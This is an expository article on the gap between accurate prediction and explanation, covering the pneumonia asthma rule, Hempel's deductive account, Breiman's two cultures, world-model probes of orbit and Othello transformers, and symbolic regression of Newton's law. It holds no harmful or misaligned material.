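# Accurate Predictions Without Explanations, and Language Models That Try to Explain What a Network Has Learned

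## What separates a prediction from an explanation

A predictor is a trained model judged by how well its outputs match observations. Machine learning has produced very accurate predictors of planetary orbits, protein shapes and the choices people make in experiments. An explanation gives the reason the planet, protein or person behaves that way, and a predictor can be accurate without providing one. Researchers have developed several methods for extracting explanations from predictors. More recently, they have begun asking language models to write the explanations, but these can be wrong in ways a reader does not notice.

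A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how much prediction and explanation can differ. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the programs produced readable rules. One rule, derived from a single set of patient records, was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than the general population.

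The rule was true of the records. Doctors regarded these patients as very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) later added a second cause: people with asthma tend to go to a doctor sooner. Anyone forecasting deaths in hospitals that kept treating patients this way could have relied on the rule. But "asthma lowers risk" is a false explanation of why the patients survived, and acting on it would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home as low risk would have removed the care that made their risk low. Whether the model counts as correct therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers a later model with the same pattern good for a health insurer but in need of repair before any doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

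The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each patient attribute one weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The team still decided against using the networks on patients. They reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. They knew ways to repair that problem, but they worried that they couldn't see which other patterns of the same kind the networks contained.

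### Hempel's claim that explanation and prediction have one form

An influential philosophical account of explanation allowed little difference between predicting an event and explaining it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises fast. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass. The premises are the conditions of the particular case (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and general laws about how materials expand and conduct heat.

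In symbols, conditions C₁, …, Cₖ and laws L₁, …, Lᵣ together entail a sentence E that describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the deduction be valid and need a law, and that the premises be testable and true. They argued that prediction has the same form, and that the deduction is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after the event and a prediction if someone derives E beforehand. They held that this difference is only "of a pragmatic character", and that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises could have served to predict the event.

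Storms regularly follow sharp falls in a barometer's reading, so a sailor can use such a fall to predict a storm. But the fall in the reading does not explain the storm, because falling air pressure causes both. Holding the barometer's needle in place would not prevent the storm.

The flagpole is a cleaner case because its law is not a rough one. The pole's height h follows from the length s of its shadow, the angle θ of the sun above the horizon, and the law that light travels in straight lines: h = s · tan θ. If the sun is at 45 degrees and the shadow is ten metres long, the pole is ten metres tall. This deduction meets all of Hempel's conditions, since its premises are true and it needs the law, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Solving the same equation for s does give a good explanation of the shadow's length. The equation itself does not specify what causes what. The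 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits the philosopher Wesley Salmon, among others, with the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

Hempel kept causes out of his definition because he thought the notion of a cause itself needed analysis, and he hoped to reduce it to regularities of the form "whenever this, then that". The flagpole example is a problem for that hope because the regularity holds in both directions. One response is to keep Hempel's conditions and add another that fixes the direction. A more radical response is to drop his conditions, because some explanations seem to need no law. "My knee hit the desk and that tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill, but hardly anyone who says it could state a law from which the spill follows. Hempel replied that the speaker tacitly relies on one. Philosophers have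 not settled the matter, and Woodward (2022) still describes the direction of explanation as a long-standing puzzle. But the counterexamples at least show that deriving a true outcome from true premises is not enough to explain it.

The asthma rule resembles the barometer, except that a barometer has no influence on the storm, while asthma affects survival in two opposite ways. Without hospital care, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but it also leads patients to seek help sooner and doctors to send them to intensive care. In the records, the benefit of this care outweighed the danger. The rule gives only the net result, which depends on whom the hospital admits, and the predictor was supposed to guide that decision.

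### Models built to explain and models built to predict

Statisticians have faced the same divide. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns input variables x into responses y. Analysts want both to predict future responses and to learn how nature connects y to x. One "culture", which Breiman estimated included 98% of statisticians, assumes a formula for the inside of the box, fits it to the data and draws conclusions from the fitted formula. The other culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts y well from x.

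The second culture judges a predictor by its held-out accuracy, which is how well it does on data kept out of its training. In one of Breiman's projects, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contains chlorine, using only its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. He set aside 5,000 at random and used the other 25,000 to build a decision tree (a branching series of yes–no questions). On the 5,000, the tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for compounds without it. This held-out accuracy is good evidence that the tree will work on new compounds of the same sort.

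Predictive accuracy is much weaker evidence about chemistry. When someone fits a model and draws conclusions from it, Breiman warned, "The conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." He was criticizing statisticians who assume a model of how the data were generated, but the warning applies just as well to those who judge models by their predictions, and his own experiments show why. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas have errors within 1% of the lowest, though they imply different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same held-out error, so that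 error can't be used to determine which solution is right.

Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards. He thought the most accurate methods would generally be hard to interpret. On a dataset of letters, a single decision tree had a held-out error of 12.4%, while a "forest" of partly random trees that voted on each answer had an error of 3.4%. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020), a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, recalled that he had found Breiman's emphasis on prediction excessive. He had understood Breiman to be distinguishing models that only describe data from models of the process that generates them.

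Shmueli (2010) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explanation and prediction call for different models because theories relate ideas, such as trust or well-being, for which the data contain only measurable stand-ins. Someone who wants to explain chooses the function that best matches the theory and uses the data to test it. For prediction, the measurements themselves matter, so any function that forecasts them well will do.

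Shmueli's example is eBay prices. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues (2007) used 461 coin auctions to find out what affects the final price. They left out the number of bidders, although it very likely affects the price, because it depends on the bidders' own choices and including it would have distorted the causal estimates. A forecaster predicting the final price during an auction doesn't have this concern and includes the number of bidders so far because it improves the forecast.

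There is also a purely statistical reason, and it is the more surprising one. The true formula can predict worse than a false one. For a new case, the expected squared error of a fitted model f̂ splits into three parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Prediction error has three parts, which are noise, bias and variance. No model can remove the noise. Bias comes from assuming the wrong form for the model. Variance comes from estimating the model from a limited sample, and it grows with the number of things to estimate. Someone who wants to explain tries to reduce bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

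A false model can predict better than the true one when there are few observations. Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated quantities, but only weakly on the second, with a coefficient of 0.1. Both quantities and the noise have a variance of 1, and we fit the model to 25 observations. Estimating each coefficient adds about 1/25, or 0.04, to the expected error, so the true model has an error of about 1 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.08. Dropping the second quantity adds a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 but removes one of the 0.04s, so the false model has an error of about 1.05. With 1,000 observations, the true model predicts better, with an error of about 1.002 compared with 1.011 for the false one.

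Shmueli therefore rates models on two separate scales, explanatory power and predictive accuracy. Ptolemy's astronomy rests on a wrong theory, yet sailors navigated by it until recently. Kepler's description of the orbits is a milder case, since it came before Newton's account of the force behind them. Darwin's theory of evolution is the opposite case, a great explanatory advance whose predictive accuracy, in Shmueli's view, nobody can test. Researchers often conflate the two scales. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, but only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing. Shmueli does think an unexplained predictor can help researchers build theories, because it shows roughly how predictable something is. If the best theory predicts much less accurately, there is still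 something to find.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, which start out random. It runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that gets larger the further the outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

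Training does not distinguish causes from other regularities. If asthma is associated with survival in the records, weights that turn asthma into a lower risk score also lower the loss, so training will favour them. Anyone with access to the trained network can read every weight and activation, but a large network has billions of unlabelled weights.

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that takes in a sequence, such as a text split into words and pieces of words (tokens), and holds a list of activations for each token. Each layer updates every token's list with a mixture of information from other tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, and most then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A language model is therefore also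 a predictor, and some of the sentences it produces are explanations.

### Explaining the phenomenon and explaining the model

When a network makes the forecast, the question "why?" is ambiguous. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is low may want an explanation of the phenomenon (why patients like this one survive) or of the model (why the network produced a low number).

People can have a prediction or an explanation without the other, and the pneumonia work includes examples of both. In the 1990s the researchers knew that the asthmatic patients survived because of intensive care, but not how the neural networks arrived at their scores. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients. They trained a readable model on 9,847 of them and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The model adds up separate curves, one for each attribute of the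 patient and a few more for pairs of attributes, so a doctor can plot the curve for age and see what each year contributes. Making the model readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all, contrary to what Breiman would have expected. On held-out patients it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The age curve has a small jump at about 86, so a patient of 87 gets a higher score than an otherwise identical patient of 85. The jump fully explains the difference between the two scores, but Caruana and colleagues did not know why patients past that age should die more often. They suggested that practitioners might treat people over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artefact of the model. The curve for chest pain was even more surprising, since a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients,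 like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but this was a guess based on their knowledge of hospitals, and the curve could not confirm it.

### Faithful and plausible

People given an explanation of a model can rarely check it against the model, so they tend to judge it by whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

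A network might give a patient with asthma a low risk score mainly because she has asthma. An explanation that cited her youth and normal breathing rate would satisfy most doctors, but it would be unfaithful because those were not the main reasons for the score. "The score is low because she has asthma" would be faithful. Most doctors would call it absurd, and it is wrong as medicine, but it correctly describes the network. The 1990s team discovered their problem in roughly this way. The rule program's rule was a faithful account of that program, and the team looked again because the rule was implausible, whereas a more plausible explanation would have hidden the danger.

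Plausibility is also easier to train for than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a system whose developers train an extra component on human-written explanations so that it can explain each decision in text. The component learns to write what a person would have written, but nothing in its training makes the text reflect how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate the two qualities, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

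Language models are prone to this problem because training on human text and human ratings favours writing that people find convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these models has put too much weight on plausibility. It gives the example of a doctor who gives a patient the wrong treatment after accepting an unfaithful explanation from a clinical decision system without checking it. Such explanations are hard to check because researchers can inspect a network's weights but can't directly observe its reasoning and compare it with the text. They rely instead on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these tests can vary between tasks and models, so how to validate a claim of faithfulness is still an open problem.

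## How a network can predict well without learning the underlying law

Training reduces a loss that depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. Two networks with the same outputs on the training examples therefore have the same loss, even if one computes the law that generated the data and the other applies a collection of separate rules that happen to agree with the law on those examples.

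### Many functions fit the same data

More than one rule can fit any finite set of observations. Suppose y is 1 when x is 1, 2 when x is 2 and 3 when x is 3. The straight line y = x fits perfectly. So does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the extra term is zero at all three points. But at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10, and the observations provide no reason to prefer either.

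A learning system still has to output something at x = 4. Its output depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when many rules fit the data. A program that can only fit straight lines will output 4. A neural network's bias is harder to identify, because it results from the architecture, the encoding of the inputs, the random starting weights and the training algorithm together. Every learning system needs a bias. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states roughly that if any function at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on average. An algorithm that does well on some kinds of function must therefore do worse on others.

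Held-out accuracy rules out many candidate models but usually leaves more than one. Held-out data tend to come from the same source as the training data, so a patchwork of rules that works throughout that source will pass the test. Breiman called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, defines it as the existence of many models that fit equally well but process the data in substantially different ways. The 32 solutions that Breiman got by retraining one small network are an example. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the Rashomon set contains every model that belongs to the same class as a reference model and whose error on the data is within a tolerance ε of the reference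 model's.

Models in this set can be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular cases. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proposes a measure of how widely their scores for a single input vary. This variation matters because a person's score may depend on an arbitrary choice among equally good models. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) concerns the same problem in forecasting, where equally accurate time series models yield different trajectories.

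Anyone who wants an explanation has to decide which model to interpret, and that is difficult. Breiman suggested combining many good models into one that predicts better than any of them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that many different combinations may also fit the data well, so the problem may just become which combination to interpret.

### An orbit predictor without gravity

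Planetary motion is a convenient test case, because one person found the accurate predictor and another found the explanation. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and how its speed varies along the way. His rules predict positions very well but give no reason for the ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force between any two bodies,

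F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides and falling stones, about which Kepler's rules imply nothing.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, as Kepler did, and then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each as a sequence of 1,000 positions, taken either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so that the network could predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and the training set contained 20 billion tokens.

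On solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on one another out of their simulations because planets are so much lighter than their star. Every simulated orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, and a predictor could have forecast all of them perfectly using only Kepler's rules, without Newton's law. Whether the network learned anything beyond Kepler's rules depended on its inductive bias.

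#### The inductive bias probe

A world model represents the states and rules that generate the data, not only the patterns in it. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with this world model should use it when generalising from very little information, as a physicist would. In their inductive bias probe, they therefore invent small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For each task, they fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on a few examples and record its outputs on new inputs.

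The idea is easiest to follow when there are finitely many states and each answer is 0 or 1. Write φ(x) for the true state behind an input x, and m(x) for the network's output on x after fine-tuning on one task. Averaged over many tasks and pairs of inputs, the two measures are:

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

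A network scores well on respecting state if it gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, and well on distinguishing state if it does not routinely give the same answer to inputs with different states. Both measures are needed because a network that always outputs 1 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

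Orbits vary continuously, so the probe measures similarity by degree. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 tasks with 100 examples each and measured how closely its outputs for one orbit tracked its outputs for another. They compared this with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network did poorly, often giving similar outputs for orbits with very different states and different outputs for orbits with nearly the same state.

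#### The force test

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force. They fine-tuned it on our own solar system, supplying 1% of the true force vectors, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated systems. They drew five random samples from these predictions, which they call galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces given numbers. Here, the formulas could use addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials.

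| Source of the force values | Formula that the search returned (F is proportional to …) |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

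None of these formulas resembles the law of gravity, and three of them leave out distance. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five galaxies, so the search was able to find the right answer.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for separate laws is weaker than the evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law. One fixed network produced all five sets of predictions, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits those predictions well and the search returns a different poor fit each time.

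The test may also have been unfair to the network. A light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so a list of positions does not reveal m₁, and the force cannot be calculated without it. The oracle was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two known force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay the same within a system, the network then only had to account for the changing distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and this time the search returned m₁ / exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong.

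In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force test to three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike the orbit network, these models had trained on plenty of text about physics. For each of five solar systems, the researchers supplied 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. The prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. Ten values are more than enough to fit an inverse-square law for anyone who suspects one, because only one constant is unknown. Most of the predictions were still poor, and symbolic regression supported that conclusion, although its formulas were simpler than those for the orbit network. The experiment was too small to establish much about language models in general, but it suggests that a model may have Newton's law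 in its training text and still fail to apply it to a problem that doesn't name it.

### Legal moves from a wrong board

The board game Othello shows more exactly what training can leave out. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A game transcript lists only the squares where the players placed their discs, so working out the current board requires replaying every capture.

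Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million game transcripts. For each kind, the move that the network rated most likely was legal more than 99% of the time. They then ran the inductive bias probe with the board as the state. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating identical boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing it (telling different boards apart). A transformer with random starting weights and no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Learning to predict legal moves therefore did not improve the transformer's first score, and it lowered the second. In the other four kinds of network, it raised the first score but also lowered the second.

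Very different boards can allow the same moves. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row starts with an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc, with discs of either colour on the other five squares. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc between two black ones. The colours of the last five discs don't affect this, so 32 versions of the row allow the same move, although those colours can still matter along columns and diagonals. A network could get all five colours wrong without any effect on its loss for that move.

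Vafa and colleagues found errors of this kind when they fine-tuned the networks to output the board. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong, but they often had the same legal moves as the true board. To check the pattern more generally, they calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others, and all five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. The networks seem to group boards partly by which moves are legal next.

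### The board inside the network

Earlier experiments had suggested that Othello networks learn something much more like a world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

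The researchers used probes to look for the board inside the network. A linear probe is a model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. It can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, so if it succeeds, the network has presumably done most of the computation. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, which was only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

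*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe computed the board and the network did not. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights, so it could not work out the board from arbitrary activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then gave a better answer to this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, a black disc counts as "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so a single linear probe for "black" cannot identify black discs at every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

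A high score means little if the input gives most of the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore calculated how accurately one can classify the squares from simple facts about the moves, including who placed each disc, without working out any captures. This floor is 80% for classifying squares as black, white or empty. Garg reports 74% for the linear black-and-white probe, which is below the floor, so that score is not evidence that the network represents the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 99% against a floor of 81%, which indicates that the network tracks captures.

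Even a board that researchers can read from the network's activations might have no effect on its predictions. Li and colleagues tested this with an intervention, a change made inside a network to check whether its output changes as an explanation implies. They altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions on that board. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got about the same result just by adding one vector to the activations in each layer.

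*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws on this line of work to describe two steps: the network updates its internal representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that this account is incomplete. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to predict legal moves when few squares are empty. Intervening on the board representation still changed the predicted moves in endgames, so the network may use several methods at once.

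#### Why the network learns some squares better than others

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains much of the apparent conflict by tracing the training signal. The activations at a given move help to predict the next move, so training on errors in that prediction directly improves the representation of any square that affects which moves are legal. If a square doesn't affect the next move, training can still improve its representation indirectly, in two ways.

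A transformer's calculation for move 30 can draw on its activations at move 20, so training on errors at move 30 also changes what the network computes at move 20. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. A transformer also uses the same weights at every move, so weights trained to track a square when it matters will track it even when it isn't relevant. They call this circuit sharing.

To measure these effects, they trained an Othello transformer and then repeated the training run, splitting every weight update into the direct part and the two indirect parts. The direct part helped the network represent the squares that affected the next move, but its contribution to representing the other squares was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both indirect parts helped with those other squares. Consistent with this, linear probes in every layer read the squares that mattered for the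 next move more accurately than the others, though they still read the others better than chance.

So a network trained to predict the next move does learn about the board, but less reliably where the board makes no immediate difference. The inductive bias probe also measures something different from the earlier experiments. Those interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves, the task it trained on. The probe measures whether a network defaults to using the board for an unfamiliar task when it has only 100 examples, which it can fail to do even if it uses the board to predict moves.

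Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues fits this reading. They fine-tuned networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer already trained on the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the first transformer information about the board that was useful for a new task, so it had learned more than surface patterns despite its weak probe scores.

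### Changing the bias of the orbit predictor

If inductive bias explains why the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law, changing the bias should change the result. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Kepler to Newton* and traced the failure to how the network received its data.

Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which starts out random. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are therefore no more related than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn from the data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the coordinates from the embeddings of Vafa's trained network, and got an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the embeddings represent it, it appeared as four blurred clouds. A force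 that varies as 1/r² is hard to compute without accurate distances.

Using fewer bins helped. In experiments on a simpler problem, a point that oscillates along a line, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But very wide bins make the predictions imprecise, so Liu and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start.

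Vafa and colleagues had also tried plain coordinates and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and its small mistakes grow until the forecast has the planet falling into the sun or flying off to infinity. To counter this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

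With these changes, the network predicted better but did not learn Newton's law. When it could use the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the ellipse. Linear probes could read the lengths of the ellipse's axes, and a vector that describes its shape and orientation, with an R² of about 0.998, but could read the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model because it seems to fit a curve through the past positions and continue it.

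Newton's law does not need 100 positions. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 · current − previous + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. The current and previous positions together give the velocity, and the last term corrects it for the force. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the network's context, the stretch of past data available to it, to two positions. Linear probes could now read the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the figure for the properties of the ellipse fell to about 0.9. As they lengthened the context in steps from two to 100, the network gradually became less Newtonian and more Keplerian.

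The Keplerian network was the better predictor. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from only two. Anyone choosing between the networks by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one that encodes force less well. Shmueli's point that explanation and prediction can call for different models also applies here, although both models are neural networks trained on the same kind of data.

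This is good evidence that Vafa's result is not a general limit on transformers, but weaker evidence that transformers can discover laws. Liu and colleagues regard their changes as minimal because they didn't build gravity into the network and only assumed that the future depends on the recent past. But they chose a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Researchers studying an unexplained phenomenon could try every context length, but if they judged by forecast accuracy, they would tend towards the long ones. D'Amour sees deeper engagement with the subject matter as a promising way to deal with the Rashomon effect. Choosing the short context is an example of such engagement, but it relied on physics that was already worked out.

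The task was also easier than Vafa's because every orbit in the simulation had the same central mass. The acceleration therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network didn't have to learn how force varies with mass.

### A readable force is not yet a law

A linear probe turns activations into a number at each moment, such as a force of 1 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2. Newton's law is the general statement that connects these numbers, and it also covers distances and masses outside the network's training data. The probe does not provide this law. Liu and colleagues had to know it already, because they needed the true forces to train the probe.

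Some of the probe's success may also follow from the prediction task itself. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives

a ≈ (next − 2 · current + previous) / Δt²

so the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next, a linear probe can recover the components of the acceleration from them, whatever method produced the forecast. A network might, for example, have learned something like a table of the pull at each location. In these simulations the table would be as accurate as 1/r², but it would fail for a star of a different mass. High R² on similar orbits cannot tell the two apart.

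The Othello experiments addressed a similar doubt by changing the network's internal representation of the board and checking the moves that followed. For the orbits, Liu and colleagues report only probes, so we don't know whether their network uses the force they can read from its activations. They acknowledge that the network never outputs Newton's equation and that a probe only works for someone who already knows what to look for. To find a law without that knowledge, they suggest adding symbolic regression or a second, "interpreter" network that searches the activations for simple relationships.

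## How researchers extract findings from an accurate network

Researchers have mostly tried three methods for learning something new from an accurate network. They search for a short formula that reproduces what the network computes, build a small, readable model from whatever the large one relies on, or study the network's internal representations.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression starts from a list of variables and a list of permitted operations, such as addition and division. A program combines them into candidate formulas, keeps those that fit the data well, alters them and tries again. It can't try every possible formula because M symbols can form M^L strings of length L. Ten symbols, for example, can form ten billion strings of length ten.

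A long enough formula can fit any finite set of numbers, including the noise in them, so the program also has to weigh error against length. An open-source program called PySR lists its best candidates in order of complexity, which it calculates from the number of terms and operators. It then scores each formula against the previous one on the list:

score = decrease in error / increase in complexity

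Suppose the best formulas with 5, 9, 13 and 17 symbols have errors of 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.019. Scored by how much each added symbol reduces the error, the last three get 0.005, 0.115 and 0.00025, so the program prefers the one with 13 symbols. The four extra symbols in the longest formula reduce the error by only 0.001.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used PySR to recover Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons service, for every half hour from 1980 to 2013. Horizons supplies positions calculated from equations of motion that astronomers have fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than telescope observations and already reflected the law of gravity.

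The researchers first trained a network and then searched for a formula that matched one part of it, because searching for a formula directly from the data would have taken orders of magnitude longer. Training a network is efficient because it can follow the slope of the error, which a search through formulas cannot do.

#### A network with a place for the force

The network was a graph network, which represents a system as nodes and the connections between them. Each body was a node, and each of the 465 pairs of bodies had a connection. The network predicts accelerations in three steps:

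1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector. The model applies this vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other.
2. The model adds up all the vectors that apply to a body.
3. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number. The result is the body's predicted acceleration.

Applying equal and opposite vectors imposes Newton's third law of motion, and dividing by the adjustable number imposes his second, F = ma. The vector therefore acts as a force and the adjustable number as a mass. This design goes back to *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, in which Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed that the functions a graph network uses to pass and combine messages have the same form as forces and their addition in mechanics.

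Lemos and colleagues trained the network on the first 30 years of data and kept the last three for validation. It predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, but its forecast orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. They then gave PySR 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. PySR tried more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the highest score had the form of Newton's law, with a gravitational constant close to the true one.

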